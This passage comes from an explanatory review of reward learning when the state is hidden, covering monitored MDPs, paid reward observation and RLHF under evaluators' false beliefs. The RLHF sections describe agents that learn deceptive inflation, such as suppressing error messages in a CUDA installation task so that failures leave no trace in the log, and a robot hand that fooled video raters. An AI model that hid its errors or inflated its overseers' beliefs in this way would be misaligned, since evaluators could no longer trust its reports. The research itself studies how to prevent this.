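But a coached father would score 7/6 every time. To give the assistant Ana's objective, someone would have to choose an experiment whose result still depends on W after coaching, such as a medical examination. The theorem guarantees that the assistant can estimate an instrumental reward, but not that this is the reward Ana intends.

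The score estimates the reward at the moment the experiment began, so an experiment may destroy the thing it measures. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary AI that values paperclips. Clippy has a closed box containing scrap metal, mechanical arms that can shape it, and mice that keep disturbing everything. Levers outside the box move the arms, and sounds from inside give some idea of what is happening. Clippy can open a shutter to look inside, but this sends the arms into chaotic motion and ruins whatever they have made. It has to open the shutter occasionally to learn which lever movements produce paperclips, but to have any paperclips, it must keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it has learned.

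Some rewards also depend on what the agent remembers. Suppose Ana wants her father to be fitter than he was at his January check-up. A new examination measures his fitness now, but she can't tell whether he has improved unless someone kept the January result. Kosoy calls a reward *semi-instrumental* if it depends on both the instrumental state and the history of observations. An agent can estimate such a reward by experiment only while it remembers the history, and if it forgets, it may never be able to do so again. Kosoy considers the narrower class of rewards, which depend only on the instrumental state, a better model of goal-directed behaviour. For any policy and any prior, one can easily construct a semi-instrumental reward that makes the policy optimal, so maximising some reward of this type is no evidence that an agent is acting intelligently.

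### What the guarantee assumes

An unbiased estimate of the reward does not guarantee that the agent will learn to act well. Kosoy proves such a guarantee for settings with finitely many states and actions, where the agent always sees which state it is in but may not know the state's reward. In her example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier.

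The proof assumes that the agent already has a suitable experiment for every state and that the expected length of each experiment is limited. It also assumes that there are no traps, that is, no mistakes from which the agent can never recover. As γ approaches 1, the average regret per step is then at most about

C × ∛[(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]

Here t is the longest expected duration of an experiment, τ measures how much the agent can lose in the long run from a bad starting position, D₁ and D₂ measure the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, and C is a constant. The agent achieves this by drawing an environment at random from its current beliefs, acting for a while as if it were the true one, and running a reward experiment before drawing again.

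The regret falls to zero, but more slowly than when the agent perceives its reward, where the bound has a square root instead of a cube root. If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows from a thousand steps to a million, the cube root falls by a factor of about 8 and the square root by a factor of about 22. The bound doesn't cover Ana's assistant, because W is hidden from the assistant. Kosoy left hidden states for later work.

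Kosoy also discusses agents that care about what happens after their own destruction, such as a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by stepping in front of the bullets. The theory assumes that the agent's observations never end. If the robot receives one special observation forever after its destruction, then all the worlds without it are the same instrumental state and have the same reward, so it can't prefer the ones in which the person survives. One could suppose instead that the robot goes on observing the world but can't act, but she thinks this is too fragile to ensure reasonable behaviour. Destruction is also normally a trap, so the regret bound wouldn't apply.

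The difficulty would disappear if the robot maximised expected utility under its prior, because its model could contain many states that look the same after the robot is destroyed but have different rewards. Kosoy considers this approach to have a serious drawback, because the agent would lose any guarantee of doing well in its actual environment, and computing the best policy exactly is intractable. She thinks an agent could plausibly keep a guarantee if it could hand risky decisions to an external adviser, but she hasn't proved this.

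### Paying to see the reward

In Kosoy's setting, an experiment can take many steps and disturb the world. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020, first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies a simpler case, in which the agent can see its latest reward whenever it pays a fixed fee. For example, an assistant might pay for a medical check after trying a particular carer. The agent receives the reward whether or not it looks, and its goal is to maximize total reward minus fees.

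Their basic model is a *bandit*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Over n rounds, the worst-case regret of a good algorithm grows like √n if the agent sees every reward for free and like n^(2/3) if it has to pay to see them. Leaving out constants, that is 1,000 compared with 10,000 over a million rounds. When observations are free, comparing two nearly equal options adds little regret, because choosing the slightly worse one loses almost nothing, whereas a fee adds the same amount for every observation, however close the options are. In the paid version, average regret per round shrinks like n^(-1/3), which is the rate in Kosoy's bound apart from a logarithm. In the standard classification, the free version is "easy" and the paid version is "hard". A problem is "hopeless" if regret grows in proportion to n, as in Kosoy's example with the blank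 observation.

In a bandit with a known number of rounds, the best plan is to pay for reports of the reward for a while and then stop for good. If the agent declines a report, it enters the next round with the same information and less time to use anything new, so a report can only be worth less than before. Deciding when to stop is difficult. Suppose a father was well in nine of ten weeks with one carer and five of ten with another. No single further report could change which carer looks better, so an agent that considers only the next report will value it at zero and stop paying. A long run of reports might still change its mind. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many reports in a row it would take to reverse the ranking, then compares their total cost with the regret the agent should expect if it commits now.

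When actions also change the state, some rewards are not worth learning, however small the fee. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the value of that position can't help anyone choose a move. The researchers built such an environment, a corridor that forks at the end, where only the rewards of the two final states are worth a fee. Algorithms that estimated the value of each piece of information did better there than algorithms that chose one number of observations for every state. The reverse was true in a simple chain of ten states, where an agent that never paid did remarkably well when the fee was high. The researchers warn that these tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

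Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, relate the problem to Bayes-adaptive MDPs, in which the agent's belief about the unknown environment is part of the state. The prior then determines how much return the agent should be willing to give up to observe a reward.

### When a monitor controls what the agent sees

An agent often can't get feedback on demand. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions and from sensors in the house. When the owner is out and the sensors are off, the robot observes no penalty for spilling water on the floor, but the spill is just as undesirable.

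A *monitored* MDP represents this with two processes, the environment and the monitor, each with its own states, actions and rewards. At every step the environment produces a true reward rᵉ, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that the reward is not visible. The agent aims to maximize the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, including the rewards it never sees, where rᵐ is the monitor's reward, often a penalty for being monitored. The monitor does not affect rᵉ, so hiding a spill or breaking a sensor does not increase the agent's reward from the environment.

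Feedback in this model may depend on where the agent is, or on a sequence of steps. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a later paper by Parisi and others, the agent switches monitoring on and off by pushing a button. It receives a penalty while monitoring is on, so once it has learned where the goal is, it should go straight there and collect a reward it doesn't see. Many algorithms explore optimistically, treating an unfamiliar action as good until its results show otherwise. The paper shows that if some rewards are invisible, an optimistic agent may settle into poor behaviour without doing the exploration that would resolve its uncertainty.

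Researchers call a monitored MDP *solvable* if some policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent could never rule out. Otherwise it is *unsolvable*, and the agent can never know whether its policy is optimal. Parisi and colleagues' algorithm stores an estimate of the reward for every state and action, and uses it whenever the true reward is hidden. It converges to an optimal policy if the agent can keep revisiting every combination of environment and monitor states, every reward is sometimes visible, and the monitor never shows a false reward. Storing a separate estimate for each state also limits the algorithm to small problems.

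### Watering plants without feedback

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2026; preprint 2025), Mohammedalamen and Bowling replaced the table with a neural network that predicts rewards. A robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants, each dry, partly dry or wet. It earns 1 for watering a plant that needs it, loses 1 for watering a wet plant, and loses 0.2 for watering the floor. An episode lasts 100 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of making one plant drier. The reward network trains only on visible rewards, and a second network uses its predictions to learn which actions to take.

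In the simplest version, the robot can ask for monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step. The robot with a reward network soon learned to water the plants well and stopped asking. Two simpler methods kept asking for information they no longer needed. A robot that counted every invisible reward as zero ended up asking all the time, and one that ignored every step without a visible reward learned to ask whenever it watered a plant.

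Mohammedalamen and Bowling then made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. This version is unsolvable, because the visible rewards could not rule out that plants on the right should be left alone. The robot nevertheless watered both halves about equally well. The network's average squared error where rewards were invisible was 1.004 times its error where they were visible, so its predictions were about as accurate on both sides. The network got no feedback showing that position was irrelevant, but its built-in tendency to treat similar inputs alike served as a prior that happened to be right.

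The same tendency caused the failure in the next experiment. The unmonitored half also contained four cacti, and watering one gave the robot a reward of −1. The robot could tell ordinary plants from cacti because its input encoded them as 1 1 0 and 0 1 1. But it had never seen a reward for watering a cactus, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this *overgeneralisation*, and the error ratio was more than 2 billion. That figure exaggerates the difference between the two experiments. Predicting 1 when the true reward is −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so unless the predictions fell far outside the range of possible rewards, the ratio was that large because the error in the monitored half was almost zero.

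As a remedy, they trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks' reward estimates tend to differ where the training data contain little information about the reward. The "5-of-10" method repeatedly draws ten networks and improves the policy according to the average of the five that give it the lowest scores. The "1-of-10" method uses only the single lowest. In the test, the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the other half also had new plants with five unfamiliar codes.

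| Type of plant | Waterings per episode, single network | 5-of-10, relative to single | 1-of-10, relative to single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New, code 1 0 0 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| New, code 1 1 1 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| New, code 0 1 0 | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |
| New, codes 0 0 1 and 1 0 1 | 0.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |

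The cautious robots watered ordinary plants more often and most new plants less. Nearly all of the reduction came from the code 1 0 0, the exact opposite of the cactus code, which the single network seems to have treated as an especially good plant. The figure of 4.01 is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 8.02). The experiment does show that disagreement among networks can reveal where a prediction has little support. But leaving an unfamiliar plant dry is better only if the plant is more like a cactus than like an ordinary plant, and the robot has no way to find out which it is.

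### Should unlearnable preferences count?

Kosoy requires an experiment for every reward, which excludes preferences about anything that no experiment could detect. The advantage is that an agent with a learnable objective can discover its mistakes. If the objective is unlearnable, the agent's behaviour always depends on its prior, and two agents with different priors may never agree, however much they observe.

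The argument for keeping preferences that nobody can measure is that people have them, and excluding one amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Parisi and colleagues warn against inferring that all behaviour is equally good when a reward is missing. A designer who drops a preference because nobody can measure it builds the same inference into the agent.

An agent could also keep the preference and plan for the worst. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that knows that going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. They recommend pessimism, which is *minimax-optimal*, meaning it gives the best worst-case result, so the agent should take the gold. If gold is worth 1,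 the chest 2 and a snake −1, an agent that maximised expected value would instead go left if it thought the chest was more than two-thirds likely. Pessimism is less useful without a safe option. In Kosoy's example, either action might lead to the bad state every time, and the best average the agent can guarantee is 1/2, by tossing a coin at each step.

The choice matters for Ana too. Suppose her father moves somewhere from which no news will ever come, and the assistant must decide whether to keep sending a carer. It knows that visits raise the chance of a good week from 0.5 to 0.8 for nine people in ten. The tenth can't bear strangers in the house, so visits lower the chance to 0.2. A pessimistic assistant stops the visits because 0.2 is less than 0.5. An assistant whose objective excludes W also stops them if they cost anything. In both cases, her father's chance of a good week is 0.5.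 An assistant that relies on its prior sends the carer, for an average chance of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If it knew which type of person he was, it would send the carer only if visits helped him, and the average would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The objective is unlearnable because the gap of 0.03 a week will never close, but ignoring the preference would leave a gap of 0.27. Unlearnability is therefore a poor reason to exclude a preference when the agent has relevant evidence from elsewhere, here from other people who receive visits, though it does call for care about where the prior comes from. If six people in ten were like the tenth, the visits would reduce the average chance of a good week to 0.44, below what it would be with no help, and the assistant would never learn of the mistake from any report. Ana might be able to prevent it because she may remember how her father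 used to treat visitors, even though she will hear no more from him than the assistant does.

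## Learning from people who cannot see the state either

Ana remembers things about her father that her assistant can't observe, so the assistant has good reason to learn from her judgements. But she can't see W either. When she says that one week went better than another, she is comparing her beliefs about the two weeks. If the assistant treats her answer as a fact about the weeks, it will learn to value whatever makes her believe that a week went well.

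*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment with a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. The evaluators judged it from a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper also cites Wen and others (2024), who found that language models can mislead people with little time or expertise into overrating answers and computer programs.

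### What standard RLHF learns

Lang and colleagues describe the evaluator by a *belief matrix* B. Each row stands for a sequence of observations and each column for a history. The entry is the probability that the evaluator gives to that history after making those observations. For a single week of Ana's, the matrix contains the beliefs from the first example:

| | W good | W poor |
|---|---|---|
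| Cheerful call | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gloomy call | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Multiplying a row by the returns of the histories gives the return that the evaluator expects, (B·G)(o). For Ana, whose return for the week is W, this is the number in the column for a good week. The evaluator then chooses by the same logistic formula as before, with expected returns in place of true ones:

P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [(B·G)(o₁) − (B·G)(o₂)]))

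With β = 1, Ana prefers the week with the cheerful call 65% of the time. If she could see W, she would prefer a good week to a poor one 73% of the time. The rows of B don't have to come from Bayes' rule, so the model also covers an evaluator who is gullible or paranoid, but not one whose answers depend on her own changing mood. A later section covers that case.

Standard RLHF treats Ana's answers as comparisons of the histories themselves. Lang and colleagues show that it then learns the *observation return*:

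G_obs(s) = Σₒ P(o | s) × (B·G)(o)

This is how good the history s looks to the evaluator, averaged over what she might observe when it happens. If each history always produces the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant. Ana's calls are noisy, so for her the result is only approximate. A good week has an observation return of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.6875, and a poor week has one of 0.3125. If the assistant coaches her father, good and poor weeks both have an observation return of 0.75.

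Let J be the expected return of a policy and J_obs its expected observation return. For the care visit and for coaching, J_obs equals Ana's average estimate when she suspects nothing, so coaching ranks above the care visit. Ana cares only about W when she answers, but an assistant that learns from her answers in the standard way still learns the belief objective. The same problem affects *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward function.

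### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A history's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Averaging these over the histories that a policy produces gives the following figures for Ana's assistant:

| | True value, J | Apparent value, J_obs | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
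|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care visit | 0.80 | 0.6125 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Coaching | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy. It shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimate and a higher apparent value. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimate and a lower true value, so it loses value while correcting an unduly low opinion of its work. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but instead spends the whole hour explaining. The adviser learns more about last week's work, but the student gets less out of the meeting.

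Neither definition mentions intentions. A policy can be deceptive in this sense without representing anyone's beliefs, if training favoured it because of the false impression it creates.

Their main theorem about these failures compares a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J with one that is optimal for J but not for J_obs. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because, for any policy, the average overestimate minus the average underestimate equals J_obs − J. If one policy has a higher J_obs than another but a lower J, its J_obs − J is larger, so it must have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate or both. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, but only to establish that RLHF maximises J_obs. The argument about the errors also holds for noisy observations,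 so it applies to Ana.

Coaching meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The first label seems right. The second applies because a coached father never sounds gloomy in a good week, so Ana underestimates him less, but nobody has wasted effort on informing her. Both definitions are based on changes in average errors, so one still has to look at what a policy does to see whether it has given the evaluator any true information.

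Lang and colleagues also work through two tasks in which an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. In one, the agent installs a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

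The table compares two settings. In the trusting setting, the installation works half the time, and the evaluator assigns probability 0.5 to a hidden failure when the log shows nothing. In the suspicious setting, the installation works one time in ten, and that probability is 0.9.

| After installing the driver | True value, trusting | Apparent value, trusting | True value, suspicious | Apparent value, suspicious |
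|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With the trusting evaluator, RLHF selects the agent that suppresses errors, which is deceptive inflation. The agent should stop when the evaluator is suspicious, but stopping would look like a hidden failure, so RLHF selects an agent that openly makes an attempt that is almost certain to fail. This is overjustification. Making the evaluator more suspicious has replaced one bad policy with another that is worse in absolute terms, though the installation is also much less likely to work in the second case.

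In the other task, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The default settings log only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A verbose setting shows that the installation succeeded, but it adds text to the log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator tends to assume that a silent log means success, RLHF selects an agent that stops after Python and still gets credit for installing NumPy. If the evaluator doubts this, RLHF selects an agent that uses the verbose setting.

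To check these predictions, Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's answers, varying the evaluator's beliefs and the penalty for hiding errors or for verbose logs. In the CUDA task, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy task, the agent's choices matched the theory except in four cases, where it chose verbose logging and the theory predicted that it would stop. The experiments confirm the mathematics in very small environments, but they included no human evaluators, so they don't measure how often people hold beliefs that produce these failures.

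An agent may also mislead people about things it didn't cause. In another example, an episode sometimes begins in a bad state by chance. RLHF can select a policy that gives up reward at the next step so that the evaluator can't tell how the episode began.

Evaluators cannot always avoid these problems by answering more cleverly. Lang and colleagues give a case in which no pattern of answers makes RLHF select the best action. Two outcomes look identical to the evaluator and a third looks different. The best action usually leads to the better of the two identical-looking outcomes but occasionally to the third, while a second action always leads to the worse of the two. If the evaluator favours the shared appearance, RLHF selects the second action, because it produces that appearance every time. If she favours the appearance of the third outcome, RLHF selects an action that always leads there.

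### An evaluator who knows the policy

Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for every policy if the evaluator knows the policy exactly, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. This is because such an evaluator's beliefs, averaged over everything she might observe, equal the beliefs she had before observing anything, and those follow directly from the policy.

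This is why the informed Ana in the earlier example averaged 0.8 for care and 0.5 for coaching. After a care visit, a cheerful call raises her belief from 0.8 to 0.923 and a gloomy one lowers it to 0.364. Weighted by the probability of each call, these beliefs average to 0.78 × 0.923 + 0.22 × 0.364 = 0.8. She could rate care above coaching without hearing any calls.

She can still be wrong about a particular week, since a cheerful call may come in a poor one, but her overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic, and it is especially demanding during training, because the evaluator's knowledge would have to keep up with the changing policy.

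### Allowing for false beliefs

A learner can instead take the evaluator's beliefs as they are and account for them when it interprets her choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this before RLHF became common, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They modeled people who plan with false beliefs or whose plans are inconsistent over time, and used the models to infer preferences from choices. They also asked human subjects to infer preferences from the same choices. Like the models, the subjects explained the choices partly by the choosers' systematic mistakes.

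Allowing for Ana's false beliefs greatly changes what an observer concludes about the cost of a visit. When her father is secretly coached, she never books the nurse, although a visit would gain her 0.5 of a good week on average. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that a visit costs her more than 0.5. An observer who knows she believes W = 1 with probability 0.75 will conclude only that it costs her more than 0.25. The true cost is 0.4, so only the second observer is right.

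But the second observer had to learn about Ana's belief from somewhere else. Ana would turn the nurse down with a belief of 0.75 and a cost of 0.4, and also with a belief of 0.5 and a cost of 0.6. Lang and colleagues cite Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) for the general point that nobody can infer both a person's values and how they make choices from the choices alone without further assumptions.

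Later work has also tried to estimate some of the mistakes. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), Reddy and others (2018) attributed poor demonstrations to a misunderstanding of how the environment works and proposed an algorithm to estimate that misunderstanding. Gong and Zhang (2020) proposed a method to infer a person's reward function together with their beliefs about the environment.

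### What remains ambiguous when the beliefs are known

Suppose the learner knows B exactly and has unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ would produce the same answers as the true one, G, exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Its expected value must be zero under every belief in the matrix, so B·G′ = 0. It must also be the return of some reward function on states. They call the set of all such functions the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant, just as they would for an evaluator who could see everything.

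With two possible states, Ana's comparisons are enough for the learner to recover her true values, even though Ana never sees W. They show that a cheerful call is worth 0.625 more to her than a gloomy one. Her belief that W = 1 is also 0.625 higher after a cheerful call than after a gloomy one, so a good week must be worth 1 more to her than a poor one.

This changes if her father can conceal a poor week. Let his week be good, openly poor, or poor but concealed:

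| | Good | Openly poor | Poor but concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a cheerful call | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ana's belief after a cheerful call | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ana's belief after a gloomy call | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ana's values | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival values | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Ana's values give an expected value of 0.6 after a cheerful call and 0.2 after a gloomy one. The rival values, under which only concealed suffering is worth anything, give the same results: 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. With either set of values and β = 1, she would prefer the cheerful week about 60% of the time, so we couldn't distinguish the two sets from any number of comparisons. Mixtures of the two, such as values of 0.5, 0 and 1, also fit.

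A second call in the same week wouldn't help. Good weeks and concealed poor weeks produce cheerful calls equally often, so whatever Ana hears, she will consider a good week twice as likely as a concealed poor one. Since her beliefs in the two always rise and fall together, her answers can't show which of them she values.

An assistant that used the correct belief matrix but settled on the rival values would try to make her father unwell and teach him to hide it. Standard RLHF would do less harm here, because it would give good weeks and concealed poor weeks the same observation return, 0.56, and so would not favour either. Lang and colleagues likewise construct a case in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than maximising J_obs.

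The learner can remove the ambiguity by assuming that openly poor weeks and concealed poor weeks are equally bad. Then only Ana's actual values fit her answers, up to a constant. This assumption is reasonable, but the learner can't infer it from her comparisons. The learner could also collect better evidence, for instance by having a doctor examine Ana's father and tell her the result before she compares the weeks.

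The CUDA task has the same kind of ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to suppress errors, so the evaluator's answers determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. A learner could match every answer by assigning a very high value to success with errors suppressed and balancing it with a low value for success with errors left visible, and the resulting agent would suppress errors.

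In the NumPy task, the evaluator's answers leave no ambiguity about the return, even though one log fits two histories, a quiet success and no attempt. To go undetected, a change in the rewards would have to raise the return of one of these histories, lower that of the other and leave the return of every history with a unique log unchanged. No change in the rewards for individual states can do this, because the same states also occur in the histories with unique logs. The result therefore depends on the return being separable over time. If the evaluator could value whole histories in any way, her answers would not determine the values of these two histories.

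Lang and colleagues tested a belief-aware learner on both tasks by building B into the reward model's training. The simulated evaluator supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories, and all ten training runs produced the same policy.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
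| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 that the agent hid a failure | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Install openly |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 that the agent hid a failure | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 that NumPy is installed | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 that NumPy is installed | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Standard RLHF never found the best action, while the belief-aware learner found it three times out of four. Lang and colleagues attribute the belief-aware learner's one failure to the remaining ambiguity. They attribute its success in the second row to luck, because their theory predicted ambiguity there too. Therefore, only the two NumPy results show what a correct belief matrix can guarantee.

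In practice, nobody will know B exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, a small error in B causes only a small error in the inferred return, though how small depends on how well the observations separate the possibilities. If the learner thinks that Ana's belief is 0.9 after a cheerful call and 0.1 after a gloomy one, it assumes a difference of 0.8 when the true difference is 0.625. It will then infer that a good week is worth 0.625 / 0.8, or about 0.78, more than a poor one, when the correct value is 1. If the calls were almost uninformative, so that her beliefs were 0.52 and 0.48, and the learner assumed 0.51 and 0.49, this error of only 0.01 in each belief would double the inferred value to 2.

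### Beliefs about features

Even an approximate belief matrix may be too hard to obtain for a complicated task, because people don't assign probabilities to complete histories. Lang and Forré suppose instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a computer program is simple or has a security flaw. The true return of a history is a weighted sum of the strengths of its features, and the learner has to find the weights. The evaluator's rating uses the same weights, but applies them to the strengths she believes the features have.

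It must know in advance which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each is present in any history, and how strongly she will believe it to be present after any observation. It may also know some restrictions on the weights, such as the assumption about concealment in Ana's case. The main theory assumes numerical ratings, and an appendix covers choices.

In one of their examples, the goal is to write stories for a particular child. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons:

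| | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Story 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Story 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Story 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The four ratings give four equations in four unknowns, and the only solution is weights of −2, 2, 1 and −1. The learner can now predict how much the child will like any other story. Lang and Forré call a model *complete* if the ratings determine the return of every possible history. This holds whenever the true features of every history are a linear combination of the features the evaluator believes she has seen in the observations. If the learner knew beforehand that the weights for scariness and moral lessons were exact opposites, it would not need the third story.

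The next example replaces the child with someone who evaluates computer code. She misses a security flaw in one sample and believes that none of the samples has one. Her ratings then carry no information about how much she dislikes flaws, and even a return function that rewards flaws fits the feedback perfectly. A learner that wrongly assumed she had noticed the flaw would instead infer that she doesn't mind flaws, because her rating of the sample is no lower than its other features would explain.

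Adding one more sample, with a flaw she does notice, makes the model complete. She still misreads the earlier sample, but this does no harm because the learner knows she does. An evaluator can therefore make mistakes and still teach a learner what she values, as long as she recognises each important feature somewhere and the learner knows what she has and hasn't recognised.

This last requirement is demanding. Lang and Forré relax it by letting the learner use a model that *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of true return and feedback that the true model can. If the covering model is also complete, the learner will infer the correct return without knowing the evaluator's actual features. But a richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so the learner may need more varied feedback or stronger assumptions. If the model doesn't cover the evaluator's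 features, the guarantee no longer holds.

Lang and Forré suggest finding a covering model by adapting large pretrained AI models. Researchers can use linear maps to translate the internal representations of language models into features that people understand, and they prove that coverage holds if a suitable linear translation exists. The translation must reproduce both the true features of every history and the features that the evaluator believes in after every observation. The proposal is still preliminary, and experiments would have to show whether pretrained models contain enough information about people's mistakes to meet the second condition.

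### Beliefs about what the agent can do

An evaluator may see everything in a clip and still be unsure what the agent would do next. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can drive straight to its destination along the edge of a cliff or take a longer, safer road. A person who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car is less skilful, it may drive over the edge.

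In their model, a person rates each action by its *advantage*, which is the return they expect if the agent takes that action minus the return they expect from the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. Both expectations depend on the policy the person imagines the agent will follow, so a learner using this model would need to know that policy to infer the person's reward function.

Dandekar and colleagues call a belief ideal if it leads people to give the labels that produce the best policy the agent can reach from a fixed set of comparisons. If a person's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1. The bound assumes that the labels contain no noise, each clip lasts one step, and the policy is consistent with every label.

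They tested the effect of wrong beliefs in a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent took a random action with some fixed probability, and simulated labellers assumed either the correct probability or a different one. The average returns were as follows:

| Probability the labeller assumes | Agent's actual probability 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
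| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the highest return in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that acted randomly 10% of the time, which did better with a labeller who expected no random actions. Expecting a flawless agent to act randomly 30% of the time reduced its return by more than 6, whereas the opposite mistake reduced it by only 0.37. The results support the claim that beliefs about the agent matter, but in this environment overestimating the agent was much safer than underestimating it.

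Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people's beliefs affect their preferences. They recruited 259 participants and analysed the answers of 138, split into three equal groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. All three groups then compared, in each of 15 pairs of clips, a faster drive with a more cautious one. Participants who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers in which participants reported extremely high confidence.

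The ideal belief may require knowledge that nobody has, and Dandekar and colleagues don't propose to compute it. They recommend showing evaluators representative examples of the agent's current behaviour before asking for comparisons, and repeating this as training proceeds. This would bring evaluators' beliefs a little closer to those of someone who knows the policy exactly. Developers could also use the examples to manipulate evaluators, since leaving out the agent's failures would make evaluators' beliefs less accurate.

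### When the learner has the wrong model of the world

Like the evaluator, a learner that can't see the state will make errors of its own. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies these errors. The learner estimates a POMDP from records of actions and observations, uses it to compute a belief at each step, and fits a reward function to people's comparisons using these beliefs in place of the hidden states. An error in the estimated POMDP therefore distorts the beliefs, which leads to errors in the reward.

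The learner must know the possible states and observations, the probabilities of the initial states, and a family of models that includes the true one. Its estimate must also be fairly close to the truth already. Even then, errors could build up, because the learner starts each update from a belief that is already slightly wrong and applies a slightly wrong model to it. Zolnouri and Cayci rule this out with a condition on two quantities. One, κ_P, is the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from any two current states. The other, κ_Φ, is the smallest overlap between the distributions of observations from any two states. An overlap of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The condition is

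α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

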